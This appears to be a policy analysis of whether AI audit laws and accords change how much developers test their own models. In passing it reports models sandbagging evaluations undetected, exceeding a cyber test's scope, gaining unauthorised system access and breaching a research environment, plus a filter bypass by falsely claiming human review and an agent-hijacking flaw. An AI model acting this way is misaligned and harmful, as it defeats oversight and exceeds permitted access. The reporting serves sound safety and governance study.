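Ball and colleagues warn against applying their results to other kinds of disclosure, especially non-financial ones. A profit forecast can be checked against an audited profit figure within a year or so, but many safety claims are never checked against a comparable figure. For example, a carmaker might predict from its tests that there will be one brake failure in every million cars. Audits could make that prediction more credible, and the tests more worthwhile, only if someone outside the company later counted the failures and could tell which were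 the carmaker's fault.

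## What AI developers test without an audit duty

Leading AI developers were testing their models before any law required an outside audit. They usually publish the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model. The largest developers also have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a test shows one. An audit law could displace or strengthen this testing, depending partly on why developers do it.

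### What developers test and publish

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how the model handles harmful requests, whether it keeps to stricter limits for users under 18, and how well it resists "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around its refusals. OpenAI also tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In one internal test, the model withstood 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. In simulations of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

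Some of the published results are unflattering. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it.

The same month, Anthropic, which makes Claude, released a new model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to a review titled *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the system card is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic had published a separate risk report in August.

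Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, research on AI and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) divides the company's tests into three categories: potential for abuse, "concerning propensities" and abilities with both harmless and harmful uses.

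Developers also differ in when they test and which version of a model they examine.

| Developer | A feature of its testing | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An Astra model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely | The tests also cover use inside the company |
| Anthropic | It assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparison with a more capable model, Fable 5 | This saves work, but relies on the two models being alike |
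| Google | It publishes a separate report on the tests its framework requires | Readers can compare the tests with the framework |
| xAI | It tested a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast | The tests could miss the effects of later changes |

The Anthropic example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. "Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The frameworks don't cover the same dangers either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers manipulation and loss of control. If a developer reports nothing about a danger, it may have tested and found nothing or may not have tested at all.

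Published documents often don't show what a developer has tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes public reporting as sparse and inconsistent. System cards often leave out details of the method and sometimes don't name the outside testers. A developer that withheld a bad result could therefore look like one that had never run the test, just as a manager who withholds bad news in Dye's model can look uninformed.

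Developers also make mistakes in their own testing. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic corrected an earlier model's card, which described a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it ran the test. Neither mistake concerned a dangerous ability, but an outside check might have caught both before publication.

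### Who tests, and for how long

Developers do much of the testing themselves, increasingly with AI systems that generate attacks. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra from an attacking system it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks. It also worked with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists several outside testers, including METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Customers with early access also ran their own tests on Fable 5 before Anthropic released it.

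Testing can take a lot of work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of testing, over three campaigns, of its safeguards against biological misuse. That is nearly three years' work for one full-time employee. AISI's part began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. These figures cover one kind of danger at one developer, so pre-deployment testing as a whole must take more work.

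### Why a developer looks for faults

The simplest reason for developers to test is to find problems they can fix. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts to get dangerous biological help from it or otherwise defeat its safeguards. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, 16 of the attempts exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and engineers fixed the problems before launch. As in the earlier repair example, such a test is worth running even if the public never hears about it.

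A developer also has to protect itself from its own models, which may have access to its computers long before customers can use the models. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It now also requires alignment tests before making Astra models widely available to staff as coding agents. OpenAI uses AI models to search its own systems for weaknesses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review by METR.

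This motive doesn't depend on what the public believes, because the developer suffers much of the harm itself. It also gives the developer a reason to test models it never intends to sell, which an audit law tied to release dates might not cover.

Developers also test their models to win over cautious customers. A bank that tests a model before buying it may find faults the developer missed, so the developer has good reason to look first. But customers' tests can also replace the developer's, as the specialist's work does in Laufer and colleagues' model. Brundage and colleagues argue that with a credible outside assessment, customers would not each have to run the same checks.

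Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits could help a developer defend itself in court by showing that it took reasonable care. A developer's own tests might help in the same way, though a court would probably give more weight to an independent report.

### Why it might look less hard

Testing can delay a release. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety teams may be pressured to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a deadline. They cite a 2024 Fortune report about a senior OpenAI researcher who resigned, saying the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. That is one employee's account of the company's priorities and doesn't show how much testing it gave up.

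The direct cost of testing may matter less to a large developer than to a small one. At an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours of testing would cost $1 million, plus the cost of computing power. A small developer could save that money by testing less and still make much the same safety claims as a careful rival, since customers can't easily check them.

Some tests are risky. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine cyber evaluation. AISI ran the evaluation on controlled networks designed to resemble real ones. Containing a capable model during a test adds to the cost of finding out what it can do.

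Test results can also help the other side in a lawsuit. If a developer finds a fault and releases the model anyway, its own report is evidence that it knew. Coors and other companies had the same worry about environmental audits, but this analogy doesn't establish that any AI developer has tested less for fear of being sued.

### When a finding triggers costly safeguards

A safety framework can also make a developer reluctant to test its models, because a bad result may oblige it to spend money or restrict sales. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

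Responding to the finding was expensive for OpenAI. The company encrypted the stored versions of the model, limited access to them and monitored all use in which the model could operate tools. It paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. It also added a similar monitoring system for customers' use, at what it calls "significant compute cost". At launch, the company limited Astra's cyber work to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

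Anthropic made a similar choice in June 2026 because of its new model's abilities. It released the model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards.

An example shows how such rules affect the incentive to test. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The safeguards cost 30 and prevent all the harm, and the framework requires them only if a test finds the ability. If the model has the ability and is released without safeguards, the developer can expect to lose 20, perhaps through break-ins or lost customers.

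Without a test, its expected loss is 8. With one, it has a 40% chance of having to pay 30, which averages 12. The test therefore leaves it worse off by 4, even if testing is free. In general, writing p for the chance that the ability is there, the test is worth

**p × (developer's own loss without safeguards − cost of safeguards)**

If the developer's own loss were 50 instead of 20, the test would be worth 8. So a framework discourages testing when the developer would lose more from the safeguards than from the danger. Society may still want the test then, because most of the harm may fall on other people.

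The developer has an incentive to test if the framework instead requires safeguards unless a test rules the ability out. An untested model then costs the developer 30 and a tested one costs 12 on average, so the test is worth 18. OpenAI did something like this with Astra, strengthening its safeguards after determining that the model *might* reach the Critical level.

Unlike lead in a rented home, a dangerous ability in an AI model can be a selling point. A model that is good at finding security flaws is valuable to people who want to fix them. Android Central reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this kind of skill. Anthropic uses the abilities of its restricted Mythos 5.1 model in a security product for business customers. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to measure cyber ability, but not to look for a tendency to deceive, since few customers would pay for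 a deceptive model.

Developers write their own frameworks, so they can change them. Google published its first version in May 2024, two major updates in 2025, and version 3.1 in April 2026. Revisions can make a framework stricter or update it as models improve. But a developer can also raise a threshold it finds inconvenient and go on testing, so a steady amount of testing doesn't prove that the framework is still as strict.

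### Trial releases without regulation

Before a full release, a developer can let a limited number of people use a model and observe the results. Guerreiro and colleagues ask when a developer would choose such a trial without being required to, and when society would want one.

The model has a single developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer releases its system to everyone or only to some users. The more people use it, the more likely everyone is to learn how much harm it does. In the second period, the developer either releases the system fully or withdraws it.

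Some of the harm falls on people other than the user, for example when the system spreads false information. The developer bears at most one household's share of this harm. It charges users the most they are willing to pay, so it skips the trial if that price covers its own expected share of the harm.

Suppose there are 100 households and each would pay 10 to use the system. (These numbers aren't from the paper.) Full release brings in 1,000. The developer chooses a trial only if it expects its own share of the harm from a full release to exceed 1,000. Society would want a trial once the expected harm to everyone exceeds 1,000, or about 10 per household. If the total expected harm is above 1,000 but the developer's share is below it, the developer releases to everyone at once when society would prefer to learn more first. A developer that bore none of the harm would never choose a trial as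 long as people were willing to pay for the system.

When expected harm is high enough, the developer does hold a trial, because even a few users can reveal a lot and withdrawing a harmful system prevents later losses to the developer. But the trial is larger than would be best for society. Each extra user raises the developer's chance of learning something, while most of the harm from adding that user falls on others. An unregulated developer therefore holds trials too rarely and includes too many users when it holds one.

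The problem gets worse if users don't notice the harm a system does to them, such as manipulation. If they overlook harm worth 5 and would therefore pay 15 instead of 10, the developer skips the trial unless its own expected loss reaches 1,500.

### Liability or a required trial

Making the developer pay for harm after it happens can solve the problem, but only if the developer and society agree about the risk. Suppose a full release is equally likely to cause no harm or harm of 40 to each household. The expected total harm is 2,000, so a developer that agrees with these odds and must pay for all the harm will choose a trial.

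A more optimistic developer that puts the chance of harm at only 10% expects to pay 400, so it skips the trial and releases to everyone at once. A cap on liability has much the same effect. If the developer can't be made to pay more than its revenue of 1,000, it expects to pay only 500 even if it puts the chance of harm at 50%, so it also skips the trial.

A tax based on expected harm could work if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. But the tax would have to be lower for more pessimistic developers, so each would have a reason to exaggerate its worries.

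Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour the two-stage policy described near the start, with the regulator also capping the number of users in a trial. In the model, this produces the best outcome for society even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. This assumes that the regulator's estimate of the risk is the right one.

In the model, the trial's results are also public, so a developer can't hide them. The model leaves out tests by expert attackers for simplicity and assumes that a trial has no fixed cost. It therefore doesn't address whether a developer that expected a compulsory trial would do less testing beforehand. A developer might do less if the trial would reveal the same faults in time to fix them.

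The paper cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of a Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a trial that a developer chose for itself. The comparison is only partly convincing because a trial in the paper's theoretical model ends with full release or withdrawal, whereas in September Anthropic was still limiting direct access to its latest Mythos model to vetted users while selling a safeguarded version to everyone. Limiting access seems to have become a lasting safeguard as well as a way to learn.

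### What government testers found

Outside testers have found faults that developers' own testing had missed. Brundage and colleagues, citing accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025, write that AISI and CAISI found problems that developers then fixed before release. Those accounts support this for some of the faults, but others were found only after release.

AISI's work with OpenAI led to more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. Some weaknesses let harmful material pass without triggering any check. OpenAI also began measuring its monitoring system against the attacks AISI discovered, so in this case outside testing led the developer to do some extra testing of its own.

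Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of filters that detect attempts to misuse its models. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the filters before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In one attack, the testers got past the filter by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the request. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that method. Anthropic says the testers found weaknesses before and after release, but it doesn't say when they found each one.

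CAISI's best-documented discovery seems to have come after release. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but found two security flaws when it later attacked the released product. The flaws seemed useless to an attacker at first, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

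These cases show that outside testing can add to what a developer knows, but not that it makes the developer search harder overall. OpenAI and Anthropic might have done more of their own testing if the institutes hadn't helped, and nobody has compared them with similar developers that worked alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers may invest in better safeguards earlier if they expect an independent review, but these cases don't show whether they do.

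The institutes also relied heavily on the developers. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models without some of the usual safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. Anthropic supplied design details and a record of weaknesses it knew about, which helped the testers choose where to look. A developer whose own findings guide the outside testers has less opportunity to leave the search to them, as in the variant of Aghion and Tirole's model where the boss waits for a proposal.

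Both institutes have endorsed the companies' accounts of this testing in general terms, CAISI through its parent agency NIST and UK AISI on its own website. But all of the testing was voluntary, and a developer with more to hide could have refused. Brundage and colleagues note that only a few developers take part in such assessments and that testers depend on developers' goodwill for access. Compulsory audits would reach more developers, perhaps including those with the most undiscovered faults, but could also change what developers write down. Anthropic volunteered its record of known weaknesses. If a law forced developers to hand over such records and punished them for the contents, they would have a reason to keep shorter ones.

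## The Illinois audit law and the voluntary schemes beside it

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first American law that requires large AI developers to have an outside audit every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Whether developers respond by testing more or less depends especially on what the law punishes.

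### Who is covered and who does the audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers with less revenue but models of that size have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but they don't need an audit.

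According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty a year later. A developer that passes the thresholds after that has 90 days before the duty applies. It must then hire an auditor every year, though the act doesn't say when the auditor has to finish. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that lawmakers had planned to start the audits in 2027. They also clarified who may do the audit, what it should include and how developers can protect their secrets, after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

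The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of the most capable models.

The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published in redacted form. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

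### What the auditor checks

The audit covers section 10 of the act, which is mostly about safety frameworks. From 2028, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

The act covers "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model might escape its developer's control, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The audit would not normally cover, for example, tests of how a chatbot responds to teenagers.

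Section 10 also requires a report with each new model that summarises the tests the developer ran under its framework and their results. If the developer has assessed catastrophic risk from internal use, it must send a summary of the assessment to the state's emergency agency every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about how well it follows its framework.

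Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test and then did what the framework requires. But the act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or judge whether the questions were hard enough.

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. This assessment resembles the audits of internal controls under section 404.

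The auditor's report must describe any material departures from section 10 and the reasons for them. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details itself, but must explain what kind of information it removed and why. State officials get the same redacted copy.

### What Illinois adds to the California and New York laws

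All three states rely on published frameworks and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two states' laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

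California's 2025 law already requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law also protects whistle-blowers and lets the attorney general seek penalties for noncompliance.

The Illinois law adds an outside auditor to check whether developers did what they promised. If officials had a 10% chance of learning that a developer had skipped a promised test, a $1 million fine would cost the developer $100,000 on average. If an annual audit raised the chance to 80%, the expected fine would be $800,000. (These percentages are illustrative.) The audit therefore gives developers more reason to run the tests they have promised, but it also gives them more reason to promise fewer tests.

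Davis Wright Tremaine lists two other additions, a ban on local AI rules and stronger channels for whistle-blowers inside the company. Staff who work on serious risks can report a concern anonymously, and a large developer must update them every month on its response. An engineer may know that a test never took place even if the auditor accepts the paperwork.

People harmed by a model can't sue under the Illinois act itself. New York's law has the same bar, while California's has no equivalent statement, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

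### What each part of the law should do to testing

Looking for facts independently is the first of the four things an audit can do, and the one the Illinois audit does least. The auditor reads the developer's records, so its work can't easily replace the developer's own tests. If the developer never measured whether its model could attack a power grid, the auditor probably won't know either. The free-riding in Aghion and Tirole's model should therefore be weak here.

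The confidence effect should be weak too, because a clean report shows that the developer kept its promises but gives little evidence of whether the model is safe. Some customers may still read it as a safety certificate. If they do, a developer could gain their trust with a modest framework and would have less to gain from further tests.

The law does much more to make developers disclose what they know. They must publish a summary of every test result under the framework, good or bad. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, such a duty makes testing less valuable.

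But that duty covers only tests that the developer runs under its framework. It can run others without listing them in its public report, and it is largely free to publish or hide their results. The auditor might see the records, but only if it needs them to check compliance. The displacement that the model predicts is therefore likely to affect what developers put in their frameworks more than what their engineers try in private.

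The rules are less strict for models in internal use. Developers send their assessments to the state in confidence, and the act exempts them from public records requests. Customers and rivals don't see the assessments, so developers have less reason to avoid making them. A court might still order a developer to hand over its own copies, because the act contains no audit privilege.

The act's definition of a serious incident protects a particularly useful kind of test, in which engineers try to make a model deceive them. A developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it occurred. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but not deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

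Deception in a model's ordinary work counts as a reportable incident, so a developer that watches its models closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. This disincentive to monitoring should be small, because the reports are confidential and the act sets no fine for the incident itself.

The law is most likely to increase testing through its third function, checking whether the firm tested at all. A developer that promised ten tests and ran eight will have to publish a report disclosing the shortfall if the auditor considers it material.

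### What the law punishes

The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- has no independent audit
- fails to report a serious incident
- departs from its own framework.

This list doesn't include bad test results, and it covers a missing test only if the developer promised that test in its framework. So the law penalises developers for departing from their own frameworks, and a developer that tests thoroughly, finds a danger and responds as it said it would has broken no rule.

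In this respect the act treats firms that look for problems better than American environmental law treated Coors, which reported its own emissions and faced a fine for them. But it does not lower the penalty for a developer that finds and reports its own violation. It provides only that the penalty should depend on the violation's severity.

The ban on false statements can discourage testing because it exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never tested for a dangerous ability might honestly believe its model is harmless and say so, but it couldn't make that claim after finding the ability. The exemption would apply only if a court considered it reasonable to make the claim without testing. A court probably wouldn't if the developer were a leading one whose competitors all run the test.

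The fines are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest developer that needs an audit takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest first fine is less than a day's revenue. Ten violations at the maximum would cost $28 million, which is about 20 days of that developer's revenue and far fewer days of a leading developer's. The fine alone usually won't stop a developer from skipping a test if that brings a release forward by a week. Bad publicity from the auditor's report may matter more.

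### Could a developer promise fewer tests?

The Illinois act lists the subjects a framework must cover, but sets no minimum number of tests and no standard of difficulty. A framework with no tests would probably fail, because the act defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risk, but one with four tests instead of ten might well pass.

Developers can also change a framework after publishing it, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The text seems to let a developer drop a test, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later. The auditor would check that the developer had published a justification, but the justification would not have to convince the auditor.

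The earlier example of costly safeguards shows when this would be tempting. The model has a 40% chance of a dangerous ability, safeguards cost 30, and releasing a dangerous model without them costs the developer 20. Suppose also that an auditor is certain to notice any departure from the framework, and that exposure costs the developer 15, mostly in lost customers.

| What the developer does | Average cost if nobody checks | Average cost with an audit |
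|---|---|---|
| Runs the promised test and adds safeguards if they are needed | 12 | 12 |
| Runs the promised test but ignores a bad result | 8 | 14 |
| Skips the promised test | 8 | 23 |
| Removes the promise and doesn't test | 8 | 8 |

If nobody checks, this developer has no financial reason to keep its promise. With an audit, keeping the promise costs less than breaking it, but removing the promise costs 4 less than keeping it. The audit therefore increases testing only if publicly weakening the framework would cost the developer more than 4.

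The consequences of weakening a framework depend on who reads it. A bank choosing between two models might notice that one developer had stopped testing for cyberattacks, and so might journalists and the developer's own staff, but they would find vague wording harder to notice. A developer could replace "we will run these six tests before release" with "we will run appropriate tests", which gives an auditor little to check. The act makes this easier by requiring the auditor to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied".

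A developer that removes six promised tests from its published framework may keep running them because it wants to fix whatever they find. The public would then lose information that the developer still has, so counting the tests in published frameworks could overestimate displacement.

### The duty falls on the model's maker

Laufer and colleagues found that a moderate duty on a specialist alone could make an AI product less safe, because the developer of the underlying model would leave the safety work to the specialist. The Illinois duty falls on the model's developer, and a company that only builds a product on someone else's model doesn't need an audit.

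In their model, that placement keeps the law from backfiring. In the earlier numerical example, the specialist adds 0.25 to safety whatever the developer has done, so a law that raised the developer's contribution from 0.25 to 0.35 would raise final safety from 0.50 to 0.60. But the model assumes that the law can set a minimum level of safety, and Illinois lets each developer write most of its own requirements.

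### Audits that developers can choose

California took a voluntary route in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes one as a framework for independent verification organisations (bodies that a state approves to assess AI systems) and the other as a registry of auditors.

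*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving these organisations. No developer has to use one. The office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law from 1 January 2029. The first Illinois audits may therefore begin a year before California has a complete list of registered auditors.

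BSA, a software industry group, objected that California was creating verifiers too early, because the state has no general requirement that private companies have their AI audited. But Illinois will need competent auditors in 2028, and a state that waits to require audits before it sets standards for auditors may find that few are ready.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given developers much more legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A draft recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that meets the standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

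That change affects developers' incentive to test their own models. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, which the developer would have to pay for. A test that costs 4 would halve the chance, saving the developer 5 on average. A developer with full immunity would save nothing and skip the test. If certification only cut the developer's expected damages by a tenth, the test would save 4.5, and the developer would still run it. The final California law therefore gives developers more reason than immunity would have to keep looking for faults after certification.

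The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations between July 2027 and June 2030. A developer whose model passes verification can use that as evidence if someone sues over an injury or damaged property, but only if the claim concerns a risk that the verifier was approved to check. The developer can't use this evidence against the attorney general or a state agency.

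The developer loses this help if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. These exceptions discourage a developer from hiding a bad result, since that would mislead the verifier, but they do less to discourage it from skipping the test, which leaves it with no result to hide. A court might treat a refusal to run an obvious test as reckless, but the act doesn't specify this.

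Voluntary schemes also depend on who joins. In financial reporting, few exempt companies choose to have their internal controls audited, which suggests that customers might not come to distrust developers that stay out of a voluntary scheme.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made further promises in an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies and the government's AI task force have since agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

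By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

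The accord calls for both an internal team and an auditor, which should limit how much the audit displaces a company's own information gathering. A company can't tell the government that its new auditor has made the team unnecessary. The auditor may also start from records that the team produces, which would make it harder for the company to leave the information gathering to the auditor.

But a promise to have a team doesn't determine how much work the team will do. In the earlier illustration of two searchers, a better auditor cut the firm's own chance of finding a fault from 0.8 to 0.5. A required minimum of 0.3 would have changed nothing, because the firm would already have met it. Only a minimum above 0.5 would have made the fall smaller, and the accord's deadlines include no such measure of effort. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also tested their models before the accord, so they may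 be able to meet this promise largely with staff they already have.

The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's own. Voluntary promises with no completion date don't seem to qualify.

### Rushed tests and yearly audits

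Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that duties tied to a model's release produce rushed work. A developer that must finish a test before selling a model loses money every day the test continues. If a careful test takes six weeks and the planned release is four weeks away, the staff will be under pressure to run a shorter one.

The Illinois act avoids part of this problem. The audit is yearly, so an auditor who needs another month doesn't hold up a product. The summaries of internal risk are also due on a regular schedule, and they cover models that a developer uses for months before selling them, or never sells. But the public report on each new model is due by the day the model is released. A developer that has promised tests for that report still faces the pressure Greenblatt describes, and it can reduce that pressure by promising tests that are quick to run.

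A good reply to Greenblatt is that a deadline before release gives an outsider some power, because a developer in a hurry will cooperate to get its model out. A yearly audit may come too late. If a developer skipped a test and released a model in February, and its auditor reported in December, people would have used the model for ten months. The threat of exposure could still make the developer run the test before release, but the auditor couldn't undo any harm already done.

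A short test for a specific danger makes most sense before release, when the developer can still hold the model back. A review of whether the testing team has enough staff, or whether managers overrule it, can take place at any time of year. Illinois leaves the testing to the developer and assigns the review to the auditor.

### Auditing the company or the model

Under the Illinois law, auditors examine the company, while Connecticut's verifiers assess particular models. A developer may release several models in a year and change them after release, so a report on each model would soon be out of date. Connecticut tries to deal with this by requiring verifiers to reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use.

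An audit of the company examines practices that carry over from one model to the next, such as who can stop a release. It also covers models that never reach customers. Its main advantage for the developer's own testing is that it gives the developer no test results to use in place of its own. By contrast, an auditor who measured each model's ability to write malicious code would give the developer a reason to stop measuring it.

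A company audit can miss a dangerous model, because a team may follow its framework exactly and still use tests that are too easy. Financial audits have had a similar problem. In a study GAO cites, auditors had approved the internal controls of most of the companies that later had to correct their accounts.

An auditor of the company could deal with some of this by repeating a small sample of the developer's tests. If the developer can't predict which tests the auditor will choose, it has to run all of them properly. The sample would still be too small for the developer to rely on in place of its own tests. The Illinois act neither requires nor forbids such spot checks. It gives auditors access to "materials", and it is unclear whether that would let them insist on using the model.

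### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, has raised the problem of developers paying their own certifiers. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. Illinois forbids a fee that depends on the findings, but the developer can choose a different auditor each year. If an auditor earned $1 million a year from a developer and expected four more years of work, a harsh report could cost it $4 million without the developer breaking the rule.

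California's rules are similar. Verification organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 also forbids registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft recorded by CalMatters would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version doesn't include this waiting period.

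Those who defend the arrangement point to accountants, whose clients also pay them. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supports AI audits, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that accounting firms risk their reputations each time they approve a company's books. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts.

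The example is less reassuring than the group suggests. Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though its own reputation was at risk. Enron's failure exposed the mistake, but a poor AI audit may not be exposed in the same way. A developer could skip important tests for years without a catastrophe, and its lenient auditor would look as reliable as a strict one.

A lenient auditor reduces the benefit of the law more than it reduces developers' own testing. If developers expect the auditor to overlook skipped tests, they behave much as they do in the table's column where nobody checks. They also have less reason to weaken their frameworks. A framework that promises a lot of testing but isn't enforced can then look better than a modest one that the developer follows.

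Developers may show more to an auditor they trust, which is an argument for letting them choose their own. The government testers described in the previous section relied heavily on what developers volunteered. But Illinois gives auditors a legal right to the records, which makes trust less necessary.

A state could instead assign the auditors and pay them from fees it charges developers. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because it divides the cost of administering the act among the large developers. Connecticut can punish leniency by withdrawing its approval from a verifier, but only after a model the verifier passed has caused the harm in question because of a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

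### What can be observed so far

It is too early to tell whether these audits make developers test more or less. No Illinois audit is due before 2028, Connecticut's pilot opens in July 2027, and California's agency may take until 2028 to write its criteria. The six companies in the White House accord have until the end of December 2026 to hire their auditors.

Developers could change their behaviour before the audits begin, as drug companies may have done in the two years before the Final Rule. The change would most likely appear in their frameworks. A developer that expects an auditor in 2028 has a reason to use 2027 to remove promises it can't keep, before Illinois requires it to justify each material change. California's law already requires large developers to publish frameworks, so researchers will be able to compare the versions.

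Researchers will find it harder to say what caused a change in AI companies' own information gathering. McCallen and her colleagues could compare many companies just above and just below the threshold for an audit of internal controls. Very few companies train models above the Illinois threshold, and most of the largest have also signed the White House accord. If OpenAI doubled its testing staff in 2027, the cause could be the coming audit, its promise to form an internal team or the growing abilities of its models.

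Connecticut will evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028. The law lists several things the evaluators may consider, including how many companies took part and the effect on innovation, but not how much testing developers do themselves. To measure that, the evaluators would need each developer's hours of testing from before July 2027.
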